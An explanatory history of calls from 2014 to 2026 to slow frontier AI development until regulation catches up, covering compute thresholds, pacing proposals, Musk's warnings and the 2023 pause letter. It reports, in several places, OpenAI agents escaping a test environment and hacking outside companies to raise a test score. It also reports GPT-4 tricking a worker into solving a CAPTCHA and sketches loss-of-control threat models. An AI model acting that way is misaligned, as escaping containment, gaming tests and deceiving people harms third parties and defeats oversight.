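# Calls to slow advanced AI so that regulation can catch up, 2014 to 2026

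## What does it mean to slow AI development, and why tie it to regulation?

Since 2014, scientists, business leaders, campaigners and eventually AI companies have asked developers to build advanced artificial intelligence more slowly. Most of them want to give researchers time to learn how to make these systems safe, and governments time to write rules and set up the offices that enforce them. The requests range from a six-month halt to an open-ended ban, though some proposals described as calls to slow down would not slow development. Nearly all concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions in chemistry, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each.

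### How developers build a frontier model

A developer first needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, data centres to hold them and electricity to run them. It also gathers and filters an enormous collection of text, images and other data. The long training run, or pre-training, then begins. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Developers don't program the finished model's abilities directly, and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

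Further training, or post-training, turns the raw model into something useful. Developers train it on examples of a particular kind of work, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and test it between rounds. They then add software around the model, such as filters, web access and tools that let it carry out long tasks by itself. They test the result for dangerous abilities and release it, either as an online service or as weights that anyone can download. A company can also use a new model internally before release, including to help develop the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reported that the company's own model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase as of May.

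Very few organisations can do all this at the frontier. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, names the five developers with the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese laboratories compete with less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025. But the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power between them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A rule that bound only these five would cover the companies that set the pace of development today, but probably not most of the world's AI computing power.

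### Where a slowdown could act

The best-known lever is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators already use it to decide which models deserve attention. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Crossing either threshold brings duties, but neither caps the size of a training run.

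In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty to cap AI training. An international body would begin monitoring training runs at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s. Reaching the European threshold would take 16,000 H100s about a week, and that is roughly one percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by what a trained system can do, but its abilities show only once it exists, while an inspector can count chips beforehand.

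Post-training needs its own limit because developers can improve an old model a good deal without a new pre-training run. The same treaty proposal would forbid post-training that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on models that predate the agreement. Many of those models already have public weights, so nobody could stop people from using them, but states could still prevent large modifications.

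A regulator could also restrict how companies use their chips without shutting any down. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's computing power among three uses: serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests several options for the US government. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability work. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The paper also proposes a ceiling on the risk each company may run in a month.

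Inspectors need very different information to enforce each of these rules. Gan notes that for the 70/25 split, someone has to classify what each block of computing power is doing. For the nine-month rule, inspectors need to know which model the researchers are using. For a risk ceiling, assessors must estimate the danger itself, which no instrument measures.

Release is the most visible step at which to intervene, and the latest. A company that may not sell a model can still use it to build a better one. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a further reason to act earlier: once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor how people run it, which may prove prohibitively difficult, so not training the model would cost far less. At the other end of the process lie the chips. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that frontier AI depends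 on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a hold on it before training starts. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity.)

### The two fears behind most calls

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The worry begins with alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Because developers train behaviour into a model instead of programming it line by line, the model may end up with aims they did not want, and they may not notice. Such errors could multiply faster than people can find them under recursive self-improvement, where each generation of AI systems designs and builds the next. There is a small-scale precedent for loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped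 a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to get a higher test score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

People can misuse a model that follows instructions by asking it for help with a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological weapon. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A company can cut off a criminal's access to an online service, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

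### Why the law arrives late

The "pacing problem" is the growing gap between rapid technological change and slower legal and institutional adaptation, as Liu (2026) describes it in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*. Legal scholars used the term before generative AI existed. (It differs from "pacing", the AI companies' word since July 2026 for slowing the technology.) The gap is wide for AI. By Anthropic's account, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and its successor two years later could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Congress can take several years to act, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June 2026 by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei has a commercial interest in which rules pass, but the comparison does not depend on his word. Chinese regulators moved early, but the spread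 of generative AI made even the terminology of their first rules obsolete, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*.

Writing the rules sooner is not a simple solution, because of a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become, in his words, "expensive, difficult and time consuming". Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that AI worsens this dilemma because the systems are opaque, change quickly and spread across many industries at once. Opacity hides the harms for longer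 and rapid spread entrenches the technology sooner, so governments have less time in which they both know enough and can still act.

There are still reasonable arguments for waiting to regulate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* observes that writing rules for a technology is wasted effort if the technology then fizzles out, and an essay in Lawfare argues that premature regulation does more damage than continued study. Amodei similarly says that a law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

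A slowdown would lengthen the period in which the technology is still easy to steer, rather than speed up legislation. That helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and what they learn depends on what has stopped. If training halts, existing models stay in use and regulators keep collecting evidence about them, but they find out much less about models that nobody has built. Delay is also not the only response. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable and favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in. Some people who have tried that now doubt that it is enough. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website, lawmakers who wrote state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree on a common pacing framework at once, though not as a replacement for legislation.

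### What "regulatory safeguards" usually means

Five tools recur in these debates, including mandatory testing and licensing. Mandatory testing requires developers to have their models checked for specific dangers. Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research that could speed up the other three. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before they proceed. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable for the law to bar a company from continuing until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, and compares this to existing requirements for nuclear power and commercial flight.

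Outside audits let independent people inspect a company's models, records and conduct. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that these evaluators can currently look and warn but cannot stop anything. A power to block release would add that authority. Amodei models it on aviation, where an unsafe aircraft does not fly, and would limit it to the same four risks, with protection against political favouritism. Liability makes a developer pay for harm its model has caused. Because it applies after the harm, it slows development only to the extent that the prospect of damages makes a company careful, and it is of little use against a catastrophe whose damages exceed the company's assets.

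The same tools can enforce a slowdown. An auditor who can see how a laboratory divides its chips can check whether it is keeping to a limit on capability research, and an office that licenses training runs can refuse to allow one. Regulation is therefore often the means of slowing AI as well as what the slowdown is meant to allow time for.

### Five requests that people confuse

Under oversight without delay, companies decide how fast to develop AI but are expected to show what they are doing. California's SB 53 is an example. Amodei counts it among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in 2025, which were meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it, and say explicitly that they are not asking anyone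 to slow down.

A fixed pause stops some defined part of AI development until a set date, whether or not anyone has used the time well. In the most commonly cited example, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, asked laboratories to halt training runs for six months.

A conditional stop has no fixed start or end date and may never begin. In the scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in *Coordinated Pausing*, evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. As *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the scheme, a developer whose model fails stops work on it, other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. A conditional commitment is a company's own promise to stop or hold back if a test shows that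 a model has a specified dangerous ability.

Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. The 70/25 split of computing power is one way to do it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, according to Fortune (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Headline writers took this as a call for a slowdown, but the blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement calls for preparing for future coordination, not for changing the pace now.

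Prohibition is a ban on building some kind of AI until stated conditions are met. Its usual target is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The standard example is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Such a ban need not affect today's products, and Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to preserve access to them.

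Any request to stop or slow can apply to one company or to many. A developer that is ahead can use its advantage to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." It needs no one else's consent, but it can do this only while the lead lasts. A collective stop lasts longer but needs far more agreement. Anthropic says the parties would have to settle what triggers the stop, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The 2023 letter based lifting the stop on a number of months, while *Coordinated Pausing* bases it on safety thresholds. The 2025 statement sets two conditions but names no one to judge whether they have been met.

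## What did Elon Musk ask for at MIT in 2014, and what followed?

Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made the first of these calls to draw wide attention. He made it in passing on 24 October 2014, while speaking at the AeroAstro Centennial Symposium, a three-day event for the hundredth anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)'s aeronautics and astronautics department. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* reports his plans to land a rocket booster on a floating platform and to settle Mars, but does not mention AI.

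An audience member asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether the technology was nearly ready (1:07:20 in the video), according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk replied that people should be very careful, and guessed that AI was probably the "biggest existential threat", or threat to humanity's survival. He was "increasingly inclined" to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", to keep people from doing something "very foolish". He compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and feels sure he can control the demon he is summoning. Miriam Kramer, who covered the event for Live Science's *Elon Musk*, noticed that he was still so absorbed in the subject afterwards that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

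Musk asked only for care and oversight, not for a pause or a slowdown. He did not name an agency, a rule or a type of AI system.

Musk was already worried about AI before he spoke at MIT. In *Superintelligence*, published earlier in 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue the goal its makers gave it in ways they never intended, and that they might not get a second chance to correct it. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned in an essay that spring that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Some months before he spoke at MIT, Musk had joined the advisory board of CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival. He had also invested in Vicarious, an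 AI company, as had Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, and said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

### How the press and researchers took it

Reporters focused on Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". The Daily Dot's writer ended by telling readers to get their hooded robes and blood chalices ready. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, mentioned regulation in only one sentence near the end, which dropped Musk's "maybe" and had him calling for an international regulatory framework. Edelstein, in *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI*, wrote that oversight was meant to prevent the machines from "enslaving humanity", which Musk had not said.

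The image got people talking, and an item in the University of Georgia AI Institute's *Newsletter 2015* said Musk had arguably "touched off the flurry" of articles on AI as a threat. But a Slate article complained at the time that the image made the policy question harder to discuss soberly. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blogger's May 2015 survey of the field's opinions, quotes the complaint and explains why researchers disliked the excitement. Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory, had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. He meant the funding cuts that follow when a field fails to deliver what people expect.

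One AI researcher answered Musk within a week in The Conversation. The researcher wrote that asteroids were more certain to destroy humanity, and that most scientists would probably name climate change as the more imminent danger. In the researcher's view, AI's biggest threat was to people's jobs, and it might widen the gap between rich and poor. These were fair objections to calling AI the "biggest" threat, but the article did not address Musk's suggestion of oversight.

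### The 2015 letter and the founding of OpenAI

The first organised response was a request for research. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a conference in Puerto Rico that Musk attended. An open letter followed on 11 January, with over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among its first signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, published as Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and says they "must do what we want them to do". It does not call for regulating AI or slowing it down.

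More than 11,000 people eventually signed the letter. They included Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, the founders of DeepMind, and several people who thought Musk's fears were overblown, such as LeCun. The letter asked for so little that anyone who wanted AI to work properly could agree to it, so the signatures are poor evidence of how many researchers shared Musk's alarm.

Musk gave the institute $10 million four days after the letter appeared. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that by July the institute had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. Some teams worked on how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, and others on how it could explain its decisions. The projects closest to the oversight Musk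 had mentioned at MIT were an Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy and a study of keeping AI-driven weapons under human control. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and the institute, compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where acceleration comes first and then steering matters too, but he did not mention slowing down.

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory meant to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written to Musk that May that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Musk argued at the launch that the best defence against misuse was to give as many people as possible access to AI. This was a very different response to the fear he had voiced at MIT. If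 nobody can stop the technology, it may be better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one, but the careful developer also adds to the competition that the others face. OpenAI later became one of the five developers with the most computing power.

### Asilomar: cooperation without a speed limit

The institute's next conference, in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, produced 23 principles for AI. The fifth principle in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), on avoiding competitive races, is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve themselves recursively. Neither limits the speed of development, specifies who would set the standards, or sets out consequences for teams that ignored them.

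Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, put the race principle to several academics. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought it would be hard to police and would depend on people accepting it. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said that a developer who cuts corners puts its private good above the public good, since it gets most of the benefit of winning while everyone shares the risk. If he is right, a voluntary principle is least effective on the developers it most needs to restrain. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, an essay by a researcher who had signed an earlier letter against autonomous weapons, argues that without openness about AI systems the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles.

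California endorsed the principles in August 2018, and the Future of Life Institute (2018) welcomed this as help in countering "dangerous race dynamics". The endorsement expressed support for shared values but did not limit any developer.

### What Musk told the governors in 2017

Musk made his fullest case for regulation in these years on 15 July 2017, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Rhode Island. There he spoke of pausing and slowing down, which he had not done at MIT.

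Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked Musk whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk replied that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to come before the harm. Normally, he said, a lot of bad things happen, the public protests, and after many years a government sets up an agency despite opposition from the companies. Society could survive that delay with car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs because they harmed some people but not civilisation as a whole. With AI, he argued, waiting until after the harm would be too late. His argument adds to the pacing problem the premise that nobody may recover from the first serious harm.

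His second argument was about competition. He said that a company whose rivals are racing to build AI must race too, or they will "crush" it, and that its shareholders will ask why it is not going faster. Regulators therefore have to tell all the companies at once to "pause and make sure this is safe". The companies can go ahead once the regulators are convinced, "but otherwise, slow down." The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* transcribes the whole session, and e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* covers the part on AI. Both contain these quotations, though their wording differs slightly elsewhere.

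Taken literally, this is a licensing system in which the default is to wait. It goes well beyond the oversight Musk had suggested at MIT, but he did not hold to it for long. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, was surprised to hear Musk suggest new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Ducey said that someone who heard only that a gas was colourless, odourless and explosive would want to ban it, and then there would be no natural gas. He asked what rules Musk had in mind beyond slowing down.

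Musk's answer was much milder. He said a regulatory agency should first "gain insight" into what AI companies were doing, and make rules for public safety only once it understood the situation. He was "just talking about" awareness at the government level. He also rejected the warning that regulated companies would move to China, pointing out that Boeing still built its aircraft in the United States. His reply left open whether Chinese companies would overtake American ones that had stopped to wait for a regulator.

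His two answers are hard to combine, because an agency that starts by gathering information has no basis yet for telling anyone to stop. To order a stop, it would also need a standard of "safe", which Musk did not offer. Earlier in the session, he had warned the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody kills them, citing the old rule in some states that someone carrying a lantern had to go ahead of every motor car.

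News reports again led with the danger, though Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, put the call for government intervention in the first sentence. Musk's later actions fit his own account of the race. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt, founded the AI company xAI that same year, and in 2026 endorsed a slower pace.

### "Overpopulation on Mars"

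One reply to Musk came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015 he told Splinter, for its article *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overpopulation there might be a pressing problem hundreds of years from now, if people have colonised the planet, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet.

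Ng had evidence for thinking human-level AI was "hundreds of years" away. Translation systems had been trained on nearly all parallel English and Chinese texts, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of them. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was partly right, since researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017. But the new models still learned from enormous amounts of text, and they improved far sooner than he expected. His estimate no longer holds, because machines now translate fluently and can complete software tasks that would take a person twelve hours.

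Two other parts of the argument look weaker now. Early work turned out to be possible. Some of Musk's grants funded research on how machines could learn human preferences, and developers now routinely train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. An AI system can also be dangerous without turning evil or becoming conscious, which Ng treated as the thing to be explained. The OpenAI agents that hacked into other companies in July 2026 were only trying to get a higher test score. Musk had described a similar case to the governors, in which an AI system told to maximise the value of a share portfolio buys defence stocks and starts a war.

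Others gave shorter timescales than Ng but drew a similar conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected several replies to the 2017 speech. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. He saw no need for immediate attention, and expected safety researchers to have worked out "precisely what safeguards are needed" by then. The author Martin Ford called Musk's concerns legitimate but thought they were probably at least 30 to 50 years off. Nine years later, AI systems write most of the code at a leading AI company, and nobody has worked out precisely what safeguards are needed. What counts as human-level is still debatable, but these forecasts are no longer a reason to wait.

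Better forecasts were available. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had predicted a boom around 2020 and human-level AI in the middle of the decade, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". A 2014 survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller found that researchers on average put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2040. Slate Star Codex, which reports both forecasts, found that people worried about AI did not generally expect it sooner than sceptics did. The two sides disagreed about when to start preparing. Neither wanted to ban AI research, and the blogger, who was sympathetic to the worried side, agreed that anyone demanding a ban was "an idiot". Even LeCun thought researchers should design precautions and set up ethics panels, as biologists had done before genetic engineering was widely used, but he thought there was plenty of time.

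### Steering instead of slowing

During a live broadcast from his backyard in July 2017, eight days after the governors' meeting, Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible". He said AI would make cars safer than human drivers and was already helping to diagnose diseases, so he found people who argued for slowing it down "really questionable" (World Economic Forum, 2017). He had not singled out Musk, but Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Musk did not address the argument that AI would save lives.

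The benefits lost to delay remain one of the best arguments against a slowdown. Zuckerberg's account of safety is less convincing. He said that people can use any technology for good or bad, and so need to be careful about what they build and how. That assumes developers know what they have built, but they find out much of what a current model can do only by testing it after training.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was at first strongly opposed to regulation. In his July reply to Musk, which Scharping printed, he wrote that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". By September he had proposed some regulations himself. In a New York Times op-ed, also available as The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he accepted that concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy were valid, but he opposed the country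 slowing down even as a precaution, because "nations like China will overtake us". He wrote that it was too late to stop AI and that the best option was to steer it.

Oren Etzioni's first rule was that an AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, so that nobody could excuse cyberbullying or stock manipulation by blaming the software. He also wanted AI systems to disclose that they are not human, and to keep or share confidential information only with explicit approval from its source. These rules have held up better than the forecasts. The first would cover a company whose agents hack into another firm, even if no employee told them to. But all three apply to what a system does once it is running. They give a government no say over whether a company should train a more dangerous one. Etzioni saw no need for that because he regarded Musk's existential threat as science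 fiction.

Oren Etzioni later wrote, in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, that certain warning signs that human-level AI was near would change his mind. The signs, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, AI systems that formulate their own learning problems, and success on limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. His example of such a version was the Winograd schema, a puzzle that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. Language models had largely solved those puzzles within a few years. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though only within set areas.

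## How did a request for oversight become a request for a pause in 2023?

When Musk spoke to the governors in 2017, the AI he feared did not exist. Less than six years later, anyone with an internet connection could use a chatbot that wrote essays and computer code. Developers had used the transformer, Google's 2017 network design, to build large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in vast collections of text. The models became more capable as they grew, so developers kept building larger ones. OpenAI trained one to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and released it as ChatGPT in November 2022. According to MIT News, it became the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, soon added the technology to its search engine and office programs, and Google released its own chatbot.

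OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also said testers had got the model to trick a freelance worker into solving a CAPTCHA.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles, decided that its milder requests had failed. In a new open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute recalled the principle that people should plan for advanced AI and manage it with care, and complained that "this level of planning and management is not happening". OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used. The institute quoted this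 statement and replied, "That point is now."

### What was to stop, and for how long

The Future of Life Institute published the letter, dated 22 March 2023, on 28 March. It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They could still sell, study and improve their existing models. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such systems.

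The letter did not define "more powerful". Its FAQ suggested using training compute as a proxy and pausing training runs above some threshold, but gave no number. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so its rivals could not have known whether their next models would use more. A compute threshold would also have missed the plugins OpenAI had just announced that month, which let GPT-4 take actions on a user's behalf without a larger model.

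The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". The next day, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter assigned nobody to check this. The letter gave independent experts the role of overseeing new safety protocols, not verifying the pause.

The institute wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. Musk had told the governors that regulators must stop all the companies at the same time, but the institute appealed to the companies first. It believed that they would like a pause but felt competitive pressure, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. That is a reasonable account of their problem, but it leaves out why any company would commit first.

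The institute wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It wanted governments, with the developers' help, to use it to set up new agencies, track large concentrations of computing power and write liability rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom the institute consulted on the text, told the World Economic Forum that governments move slowly and that the pause was needed so that "regulation can catch up".

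The people behind the letter did not expect to finish in six months, and acknowledged in the FAQ that the work would "undoubtedly take longer". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's AI methods whom the institute had also consulted, told a press conference that six months would not be enough but "we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By April the institute was describing a pause with no end date, which would last until laboratories had protocols to ensure safety. This undercuts its answer to people who worried that other countries would catch up. It told them that six months was too short for that, but a pause long enough to finish the work would have given rivals more time.

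### A plan for the six months

On 12 April 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a companion paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, with seven recommendations for governments. The most ambitious concerns computing power, which governments can measure more easily than talent, data or algorithms. The paper cites an outside estimate that GPT-4 took about eight times as much training compute as the next largest model, and about seventy times as much as its 2020 predecessor, GPT-3.

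This proposal would require companies to complete a full risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Cloud providers and chip suppliers would have to know who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. It is the only one of the seven proposals that could stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it. It offers a workable version of the licensing system Musk had sketched for the governors, although the paper leaves the agency to choose the threshold.

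Accredited outside auditors would also have to certify powerful general-purpose models before release. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from these models, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Governments would require hidden marks in AI models so that a developer could trace a leak, which Meta had failed to do after somebody put its LLaMA model on the internet in early March. The paper also recommends public funding for safety research. It cites an estimate, which it notes is probably too low, that only about 100 people in the world worked on the subject full time, while private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022. Laws and technical standards would help people distinguish chatbots from humans and synthetic images from real ones.

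Most of these measures did not require a pause, since a legislature can pass a liability law or fund research while companies keep training models. The institute conceded that governments might not finish within six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still". That argument is strongest for audits, because auditors need time to work out how to test a model, and their tests may be out of date if a much stronger model arrives before they finish.

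### The recombinant DNA precedent

The institute pointed to biology as proof that scientists had done something like this before. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's group at Stanford and other researchers learned to combine genes from different species, and some of the work involved a virus that causes tumours. Nobody knew whether the altered organisms could endanger public health. Researchers at a 1973 conference decided to make their concerns public, and in 1974 leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* announcing a voluntary halt, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts.

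The halt covered experiments with recombinant DNA until an international conference could assess the risks. That conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, where the institute would draw up its AI principles 42 years later. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that researchers should design containment into their experiments and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They also sorted experiments into classes, each with its own level of containment. *Governing with public engagement* notes that the conference led to guidelines and advisory committees in the United States, and the institute credits the conference with "huge progress in biotechnology".

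The two cases have much in common. In both, researchers raised the alarm about their own field under great uncertainty and asked for a temporary stop so that rules could be written. The biologists also heard the same objection, that precautions would hold back useful research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at an earlier meeting, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, and said that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

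But the biologists who asked for the halt were largely the people who would have to stop. The Decoder reported that early signatories of the AI letter included three researchers from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI. The companies they wanted to stop also had investors and paying customers. Biologists could tell whether a planned experiment fell under the halt and knew that a conference would review the halt, whereas AI companies had only the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" as a guide, and the institute had scheduled no such conference. Biologists could also resume risky work behind physical barriers, while AI developers had no agreed scale of danger or containment for each level.

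Historians and scientists also disagree about how well Asilomar worked. *Scientific slop*, an article about AI and genomics, argues that molecular biologists dominated the conference to protect their freedom to do research, and that they dropped most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew. *Scientific slop* calls this a failure of substance, but the biologists may have dropped the restrictions because years of experiments had not produced the feared outbreaks. They also had a selfish reason to act. They feared that a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions", according to *Trust in Science*. American AI companies had much less reason to fear such restrictions in March 2023.

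Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, thought Asilomar had been right for biology but irrelevant to AI. In an online conversation with Yann LeCun, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, he said that a virus can escape from a laboratory, but an AI system could escape only by outsmarting billions of people, which he called implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment without outsmarting billions of people.

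### Who signed, and who did not

More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March. The institute counted over 20,000 signatures by mid-April, 27,565 by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. Besides Musk, Bengio and Russell, the signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the psychologist Joshua Greene, who had warned in 2017 about developers cutting corners. Emad Mostaque also signed, although his company, Stability AI, made a popular image generator.

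The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. An Anthropic spokesman told Kahn that debating different approaches to safety was helpful, but did not endorse the pause. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, was still working at Google and kept his criticism to himself until he left that spring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, explained in TIME that he refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

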